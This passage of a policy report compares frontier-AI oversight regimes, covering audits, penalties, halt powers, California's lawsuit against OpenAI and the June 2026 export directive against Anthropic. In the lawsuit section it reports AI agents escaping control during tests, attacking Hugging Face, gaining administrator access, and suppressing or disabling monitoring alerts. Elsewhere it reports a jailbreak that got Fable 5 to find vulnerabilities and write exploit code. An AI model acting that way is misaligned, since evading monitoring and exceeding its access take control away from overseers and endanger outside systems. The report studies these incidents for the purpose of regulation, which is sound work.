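The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would deal with lenient frameworks more directly. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days from the act's passage to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A developer could then break the law if its framework promised too little.

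The bill has two levels of scrutiny:

- Large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their frameworks, much as in Illinois. A company qualifies if it had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an assessment by a private organisation licensed by the government. The assessor would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the company follows them.

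The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws treat as small, because a developer can spend billions before it earns much. But the under secretary could only raise, not lower, the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to lower the computing threshold.

The definition of acceptable risk is also debatable. A model would pass if its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A developer that predicts enormous economic benefits could use this test to justify a considerable chance of disaster, especially since its shareholders would get some of the benefits while the harm could fall on anyone.

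Congress could also weaken regulation by overriding, or "pre-empting", state law without putting much in its place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York's amended law and the Illinois act both came after the order.

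Illinois's law would let a developer comply with any future federal rules instead, but only if those rules also require independent audits at least as demanding as the state's. New York allows a similar substitution only for incident reports. Neither provision would protect the state laws if Congress expressly overrode them.

### How much would a violation cost?

The state penalties are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That is about $7.4 million an hour, so the company would take in enough to cover the maximum penalty for a first violation in roughly eight minutes, and the $3 million penalty for a later one in about 24 minutes.

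Even for a company that only just qualifies as large, with revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. If the state detects only half of all violations, the expected penalty for a first violation falls to $500,000. Delaying a major release by one day could easily cost more.

The EU's maximum fine is much larger. If Anthropic's annual turnover were $65 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.95 billion, or 650 times the highest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois. A fine that large could change a decision about a release, provided the company believes the Commission would impose it.

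State penalties could add up, because they apply to each violation and the New York and Illinois laws do not specify how to count violations. A court might treat a year of missed tests as one violation or as dozens. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might force a company to hand over internal documents. For a company trying to attract investors or win government contracts, these consequences could do more harm than the penalty itself.

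### California's case against OpenAI

The most important enforcement action so far relies on older, more general law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also reports a claim that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

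The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself disclosed more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests, though these disclosures don't establish that 80 cyberattacks occurred. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice of a flawed testing environment.

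OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests, which supports his point about the industry but does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people. No court has ruled on the allegations.

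California is suing to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If the state wins, the order would legally constrain OpenAI's internal testing, which most outside assessors cannot observe.

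The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. Eighty incidents would come to $200,000 per defendant, while a million misled customers would come to $2.5 billion.

One possible reason to use the older laws is that the new ones define a serious incident narrowly. In the New York and Illinois texts, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anyone. The attack might still count under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to evade monitoring, but the state would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model, even without an injury.

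The lawsuit also shows that a public authority can demand evidence. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, which no rating body could have done. But some of the evidence in the complaint came from OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that such disclosures are legally risky, which is an argument for making them compulsory for all developers.

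Other states have sued OpenAI over its chatbot. Florida's complaint accuses the company of putting speed to market ahead of safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the state's Attorney General. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had sued over harm to children and other users before California did. These suits suggest that general consumer law can punish a misleading safety claim even where no AI statute applies.

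The Federal Trade Commission could do something similar nationally, since it polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Axios reported that the commission's inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. An inquiry can end without a case. When the commission establishes deception, it often obtains an order first and seeks fines only if the company violates it, so a first broken safety promise might cost a developer little.

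### What happens after a bad audit?

No US state law automatically restricts a release because of a third party's finding. Suppose an Illinois auditor reports in 2028 that a developer skipped a test required by its own framework. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, withdraw the model or delay the next one.

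The penalty clause covers developers that fail to have an audit, but not those that do badly in one. The attorney general could still use the audit report as evidence that the developer broke its framework. That would require a lawsuit, and since audits are annual, the model might have been in use for many months by then.

In Europe, a developer considers an evaluator's bad result when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and includes it in its report to the AI Office. A signatory that released the model anyway would have to defend that decision to an authority that can fine it. This gives the finding more weight than in Illinois, but the Commission still has to decide to act.

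The FRONTIER Act would come closer to making consequences automatic. Licensed assessors would need a procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer takes it, and the government would write rules on when such action is mandatory. But the bill's firmest consequence is for assessors. The government would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

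## Who can stop a deployment, and how would such a power work?

If an authority can only fine a developer after a bad audit, the model may stay in use. Stopping it requires a halt power, the legal authority to delay, restrict or withdraw a deployment. China's internet regulator can block a public release in advance, and the European Commission can restrict or recall a model already on the market. The US has no law written for this purpose, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline three days after their launch.

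### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission four powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026, and each can lead to the next.

1. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state its purpose and set a deadline.
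2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents do not settle the matter, or the Commission suspects a large-scale risk, its AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. An official panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert.
3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding.
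4. **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a provider that refuses any of these requests or supplies misleading information. It must hear the provider first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under Article 92, a private evaluator whom the Commission appoints as an expert can test a model even if the developer would rather not give access, a power that no rating body has.

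The Commission's power to recall a model is limited. Article 93 lets it "request" a recall, and the penalty for refusing is a fine. A developer that expected to earn more than the fine could in theory keep its model on the market, although few companies would want an open conflict with the Commission. The articles also suit a careful investigation better than an emergency, because they set no deadline for the Commission to finish and do not provide for an interim order while it gathers evidence.

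These powers largely do not apply to internal deployment. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

There is no public record of the Commission restricting, recalling or fining anyone under these articles. It may have sent requests for information, which can stay confidential. Four months is also a short time for a process with this many steps.

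### China's filing requirement

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this requirement covers any general chatbot.

The company tests its own model or hires someone to do it. The rules' technical requirements, first published in 2024, call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate sample of questions it should not answer. The company submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews them and passes the file to the national office. A service that succeeds gets a filing number.

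The procedure is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company cannot launch a service without it. The regulator can also order a company to suspend a service after launch if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had accepted filings for 346 services, so the requirement has not kept Chinese developers off the market.

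The filing is a weak check on catastrophic risk. The assessment mostly covers content, including political content. A 90% pass rate makes sense for that purpose, but it would be a strange standard for a model that could help somebody build a weapon, where one detailed answer might be enough. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, including those it uses only internally. On their face, the rules do not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights for users abroad.

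### The June 2026 directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners that defend computer systems. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company says the government tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

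Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm on 12 June and switched off both models for everyone that night.

The letter covers both Mythos and Fable 5, although some accounts describe the order as a ban on Mythos for foreigners and others as a suspension of Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the US. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US.

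The directive did not bar Americans from using the models, but in practice it was a worldwide recall. Americans lost access too because, as Anthropic explained, the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

#### A disputed legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department send a company a private notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, saying that it needs a licence because its exports might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export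 Controls Directive"* (2026), the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chips bound for China but had never used one to restrict access to an AI model.

The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no underlying technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

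The government could reply that foreign developers copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on transfers to foreigners inside the US already exempt compiled software, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and considers the authority plausible, partly because some of a model's outputs, such as material for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology.

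No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

#### How dangerous was the flaw?

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

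Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

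If that is right, removing Fable 5 did almost nothing to hinder an attacker using this technique. The company with the most to gain from this comparison made it, but the government has not published its own. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". He said assessing models was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), S&P Global (2026) reports. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

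#### How the government lifted it

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order to let listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but he left Fable 5 blocked. Mythos 5 became available again first, despite having fewer safeguards, because its users were few and known. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes him reserving the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the restrictions if circumstances changed.

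He removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The 30 June letter covers both Mythos and Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, although S&P Global later called the reversal partial.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised to look for security risks, to report malicious activity and, in a commitment that went well beyond fixing the flaw, to work with the government on the release of future models.

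#### What the critics wanted to know

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick a list of questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had required and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, who could restore access, and by what criteria. A company facing a halt order would ordinarily expect the order to include most of these answers.

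Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to. On the day it switched off its models, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The request to OpenAI

About two weeks after the directive, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, a family of models that includes Sol. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began the launch on 26 June with around 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The administration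 had lifted the limits by 8 July.

OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites unnamed sources who said Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously after what had just happened to Anthropic.

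The executive order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Asked what would happen if a developer did not volunteer, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

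Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November, may replace this arrangement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a business group, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. It also describes a planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, but the changes reported so far concern incident reports, audits and state law rather than a power to halt deployment.

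### When is a halt worth its cost?

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to delay a model. The numbers here are invented. The delay would cost $50 million. If the model has a serious defect, the delay would let the developer repair it and would avert an expected $5 billion of harm. If it has no defect, the delay achieves nothing. The regulator should halt the release when

probability of a defect × $5 billion > $50 million

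which means whenever the probability is above 1%.

Past experience suggests that 2% of such models have a serious defect. With no other information, the regulator should therefore halt. It can do better by ordering a deep audit, which catches 80% of serious defects and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. Out of 10,000 models, the audit would correctly flag 160 of the 200 with a serious defect and wrongly flag 980 of the 9,800 without one.

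- After a warning, the probability of a defect is 160 ÷ (160 + 980), or 14%. The regulator should halt.
- After a clean result, it is 40 ÷ (40 + 8,820), or 0.45%. The regulator should let the release go ahead.

Now suppose the regulator has only a weak safety grade to rely on, where 50% of defective models get a bad grade but so do 40% of sound ones.

- After a bad grade, the probability is 100 ÷ (100 + 3,920), or 2.5%.
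- After a good grade, it is 100 ÷ (100 + 5,880), or 1.7%.

Both are above 1%, so the regulator would halt the release whatever the grade, even though the grade contains a little information.

In this example, the audit saves the regulator about $24 million per model compared with always halting, which costs $50 million per model. With the audit, the regulator halts 11.4% of models. Averaged across all models, those halts cost $5.7 million and missed defects cost $20 million, for a total of $25.7 million per model. An audit at the moderate level that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost more than $1 million, so it could easily pay for itself if it were this accurate, but nobody has measured whether it would be.

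The weak grade would change the decision only if the starting probability were already very close to the threshold, between about 0.8% and 1.2%. The deep audit would change it if the starting probability were anywhere from about 0.13% to 4.3%. A rating body that wants its grades to affect releases would gain more from better evidence than from a finer scale.

The 1% threshold depends on the assumptions about cost and harm.

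| Change to the example | Cost of delay | Harm averted | Halt if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% |
| Customers also lose $100 million | $150 million | $5 billion | 3% |
| The halt costs six times as much because it lasts longer | $300 million | $5 billion | 6% |
| Rival models would cause 60% of the harm anyway | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.5% |
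| The defect is less serious | $50 million | $300 million | 17% |

A warning from the deep audit implies a 14% risk, which would justify a halt in every row except the last. The developer may have a higher threshold than the regulator. If it would bear only a tenth of the $5 billion, it would have $500 million at stake and would want to wait only if the risk exceeded 10%. At risks between 1% and 10%, the developer would release a model that the regulator should stop, even if both agreed on the evidence.

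### What a halt order should contain

The questions from Congress and the arithmetic above suggest what a law would need to specify. The time periods in this table are illustrative.

| Element | A workable rule | The June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence of a serious danger that the model adds to those already available, a serious incident, or a refusal to provide evidence | A reported way around the safeguards, with no published comparison to other models |
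| Standard of proof | Reasonable grounds for a short halt; repeated tests by independent people for a longer one | None stated |
| Interim order | Immediate, for up to 14 days, and limited to the dangerous function if possible | Immediate, covering every use by foreign persons |
| Time limit | 90 days, renewable only with fresh evidence | "Until further notice" |
| Appeal | A court hearing within a week, partly in private to protect secrets | No special procedure; a customer sued |
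| Lifting | Conditions written into the order, a named decision-maker and a deadline for retesting | Negotiation between the company and officials |
| Internal deployment | Covers use by staff and by AI agents, but allows repair work | Barred foreign staff only |
| Open weights | Notice to the regulator before publication | Did not arise, since both models were closed |

The trigger is the hardest part to write well. Almost every safeguard has some weakness, and Anthropic warned that recalling a model over each narrow weakness would stop all new releases. After the directive, Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, proposed scoring such weaknesses on four questions: how much ability the technique for exploiting the weakness adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover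 it. The finding about Fable 5 would score low on the first question if weaker models could do the same. A regulator could adapt this scale and publish the score at which it will act, though developers should not be the only people to draft it.

A lower standard of proof makes sense at the start because a short halt is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent, and because the regulator may not have had time to test anything. As the halt continues, it costs more, and the regulator has less justification for lacking better evidence. If the deep audit gives a warning about a model and a second, independent audit of the same quality then finds nothing, the probability of a defect falls from 14% to 3.5%. That probability is high enough to justify the cheap delay in the example, but not one that costs $300 million.

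An interim order should also be as narrow as the technology allows. If the worry is hacking, the developer could switch off cybersecurity tasks and leave the rest of the model running. Anthropic's filters now do something similar by sending blocked requests to an older model. Restricting access by nationality was impossible to carry out at a few hours' notice, even though it looked narrower than a full recall. A regulator should therefore ask the developer what it can implement, even if there is only an hour to ask.

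Internal deployment needs its own rule because a ban on sales would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which was driven by an unreleased OpenAI model. An order could require the company to disconnect a model from the internet, stop its agents or limit it to a secure test environment. It should exempt the people repairing the model. Rozenshtein pointed out that the June directive risked shutting out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A regulator cannot halt internal use it does not know about, so this part of the power works only if developers have to report such use.

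No order can recall open weights that people have already downloaded, so a halt power that covers open models has to include a waiting period before publication, such as the 30 days in the American voluntary scheme. The regulator can test the model and object during that period. After publication, the regulator could still order large cloud companies to stop offering the model, which would reduce its use but not end it.

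### Mistakes, politics and rivals abroad

The most obvious objection is that regulators will halt safe models. In the worked example, only 14% of models with a warning have a serious defect, so about six out of seven halts would be mistaken. Halts would still be worthwhile, because each warning represents about $700 million of expected harm, while a delay costs $50 million. But this depends on the size of the harm, which the regulator could overestimate. If the defect would cause $300 million of damage, the same warning would not justify a halt. Retesting and time limits shorten mistaken halts but cannot prevent them.

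Delay also hurts people who would have used the model well. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the June restrictions. OpenAI made a similar complaint about GPT-5.6, saying that the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders", according to Cybersecurity Dive. These losses should count as part of the harm from delay, and in the example they can raise the threshold from 1% to 3%. Exempting trusted users, as the government did for Mythos 5 on 26 June, reduces the losses. But officials then decide who gets the best tools, and Altman objected to "the government picking the customers". Published criteria for exemptions would help, as long as any company that met them was entitled to access.

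Critics of the June directive worry most about political misuse, and they have some reason to. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Two weeks later the government did limit GPT-5.6, which counts against a simple vendetta. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with penalties after its own. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government had good reasons for treating the companies differently.

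A law can make a halt power harder to misuse by requiring the regulator to apply the same tests to every comparable model, publish its reasons and defend them quickly in court. Courts have shown some willingness to intervene. In Anthropic's lawsuits over its treatment by the Pentagon, one court permanently blocked a designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another designation, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Informal pressure is harder to address. OpenAI had no decision to appeal because, officially, it had agreed to wait. A halt law would need to make a formal order the only lawful way for officials to restrict a release. Otherwise, they could avoid the law's protections by informally asking a developer to wait.

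The remaining objection is that a developer or its customers could go abroad. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can track. Software has few such chokepoints. Moving its headquarters would not help a developer much, because the EU's rules apply to any model offered in the EU, and China's apply to any covered service offered to the Chinese public, wherever the provider is based. A developer could give up one of those markets, but giving up the US, the EU and China together would be very expensive.

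Halting a domestic model does less good if a foreign developer already offers the same dangerous ability, because the halt prevents only the harm that the rival would not cause. In the example, a rival that would cause 60% of the harm anyway raises the threshold for a halt from 1% to 2.5%. The regulator should then no longer halt a model on the 2% starting probability alone, though it should still act on a warning from a deep audit. If the rival's model would cause all of the harm, a halt would prevent none of it, and the regulator would do better to warn the people at risk and give them the model so they can defend themselves.

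## Should a private rater, a licensed verifier or a public authority hold these powers?

One organisation could see the evidence, judge it and stop a deployment, or several could share the work. Most proposals for frontier AI fit one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees | Who judges | Who stops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rater | The rater, as far as developers allow | The rater | Nobody | The AI Safety Index |
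| Licensed verifier | A private firm with a legal right of access | The firm, against goals that government sets | The firm, through penalties or by withholding approval | Regulatory markets |
| Auditor and authority | A private auditor, which reports to government | The auditor, then the authority | The authority | The FRONTIER Act |
| Public inspectorate | Government inspectors | The inspectorate | The inspectorate | Proposed federal AI charters |

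### The case for each

An independent rater can grade developers without anyone's permission. The Future of Life Institute could give xAI, a military supplier, a failing grade without fear of losing a licence, and it could grade the Chinese developer DeepSeek without a treaty. An unfair F would also harm a developer much less than an unfair order to halt deployment. Optimists add that developers have their own reasons to invite scrutiny. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Global Security Mag that AI models going rogue are "an actual business risk". Developers have less of a business reason to invite scrutiny of dangers that mainly threaten other people.

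*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the best-developed case for licensed verifiers. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded and works for Anthropic, a company their scheme would regulate. They argue that governments cannot write technical rules for AI as they do for toys. In Canada, a soft toy fails if a flame lights its fabric within a second and then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less, but nobody has an equivalent test for "fair" or "robust" AI.

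Governments therefore leave the details to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. Hadfield and Clark object that these engineers make political choices, such as how much discrimination to tolerate, without answering to voters. The public must also pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards.

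Under the regulatory markets proposal, government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each company must hire one of these regulators, which decides how to test its clients, monitors them and penalises violations. Government audits the regulators. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), specifies that regulators compete for clients but not on how well they achieve the public goals. They should therefore gain business by finding cheaper methods rather than by being lenient.

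Licensing private verifiers works best when government can measure the outcome. It can count accidents involving self-driving cars, but AI catastrophes are too rare to judge verifiers by. Suppose government accepts a 0.1% chance per year that any one developer causes a catastrophe, and a lax verifier lets each of its nine clients run a 1% risk. There would still be a 40% chance of ten years without a catastrophe (0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40), so government might well renew the licence of a verifier that was ten times too lenient. It could judge verifiers by test results or near misses instead, but then somebody has to decide which results are good enough, which is the technical problem the scheme was meant to solve.

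American bills call such firms independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom, a non-profit, says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that it developed the model, and argues that without IVOs the public has to rely on what developers choose to reveal. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have the attorney general choose the verifiers, while California's SB 813 would leave the choice to a state agency. A bill in the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have had the state's IT agency license them, but the legislature opted for a study of whether licensing is feasible.

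The FRONTIER Act uses licensed verifiers, but only the government can order a halt. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary must justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

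The bill also makes it harder for a developer to soften a report. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the verifier must send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The government can order an extra assessment to check the findings, much like the repeated readings in Gujarat. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, likes this division of labour because it draws on specialists' expertise and capacity, and the Commerce Department intervenes only in an emergency.

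But if a verifier finds that a model's safeguards are inadequate and no catastrophe is imminent, the verifier can recommend corrections but the secretary cannot use the emergency power. Revisions that Trahan outlined on 19 November would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The full text was still unpublished ten days later.

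Supporters of a public inspectorate think government should control a decision this important from start to finish. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke licences when necessary. His company, OpenAI, now backs the third-party audits in the FRONTIER Act but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Joseph Miller, the founder of PauseAI UK, told CBS that government needs to lead because developers probably won't take strong enough measures otherwise.

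Several bills would give public authorities some of these powers. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to renew a federal charter every ten years. The government would test high-risk systems in its own isolated facilities before release, and its inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Energy Department run standardised and sometimes classified tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

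A public body can still miss the most important risks if the law that sets its powers is too narrow. The Senate bill's definition of "deploy", reproduced on Congress.wiki, covers only access outside the developer's custody. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after an incident outside structured testing, and only for systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act, which uses private verifiers, explicitly covers internal use.

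### What happened when the FAA delegated work to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before anyone can sell the aircraft for commercial use, but it has long let manufacturers do much of the checking. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people on Boeing's payroll could approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

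The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

A panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions, the Transportation Department's inspector general and a House committee investigated the certification and found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without key FAA engineers knowing. The House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to react to the software in a simulator, with a result he called catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

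These people worked for the company they were checking, so the case counts most strongly against self-certification. An outside verifier would be more independent, though less so if the developer chose and paid it. The inquiries also show how an authority can lose its ability to judge a system. The FAA still gave the final approval, but it understood the system too poorly for that approval to provide much assurance of safety.

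The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. In December 2018, the agency's own analysis estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the US did. Supporters of a public inspectorate therefore need to explain how it would have both the authority and the will to stop a leading domestic company.

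Congress kept delegation afterwards, but in 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act for the agency and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head had told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

### Resident bank examiners

Clubic reports that Anthropic concedes its comparison between METR's embedded team and resident bank examiners is imperfect. Both groups work inside the companies they assess, but they have very different powers. The table covers American examiners.

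| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Statute | Anthropic's agreement |
| If the company obstructs the work | Its staff may be committing a crime | METR can object publicly |
| Interviews | Examiners can question staff under oath | Staff choose what to share |
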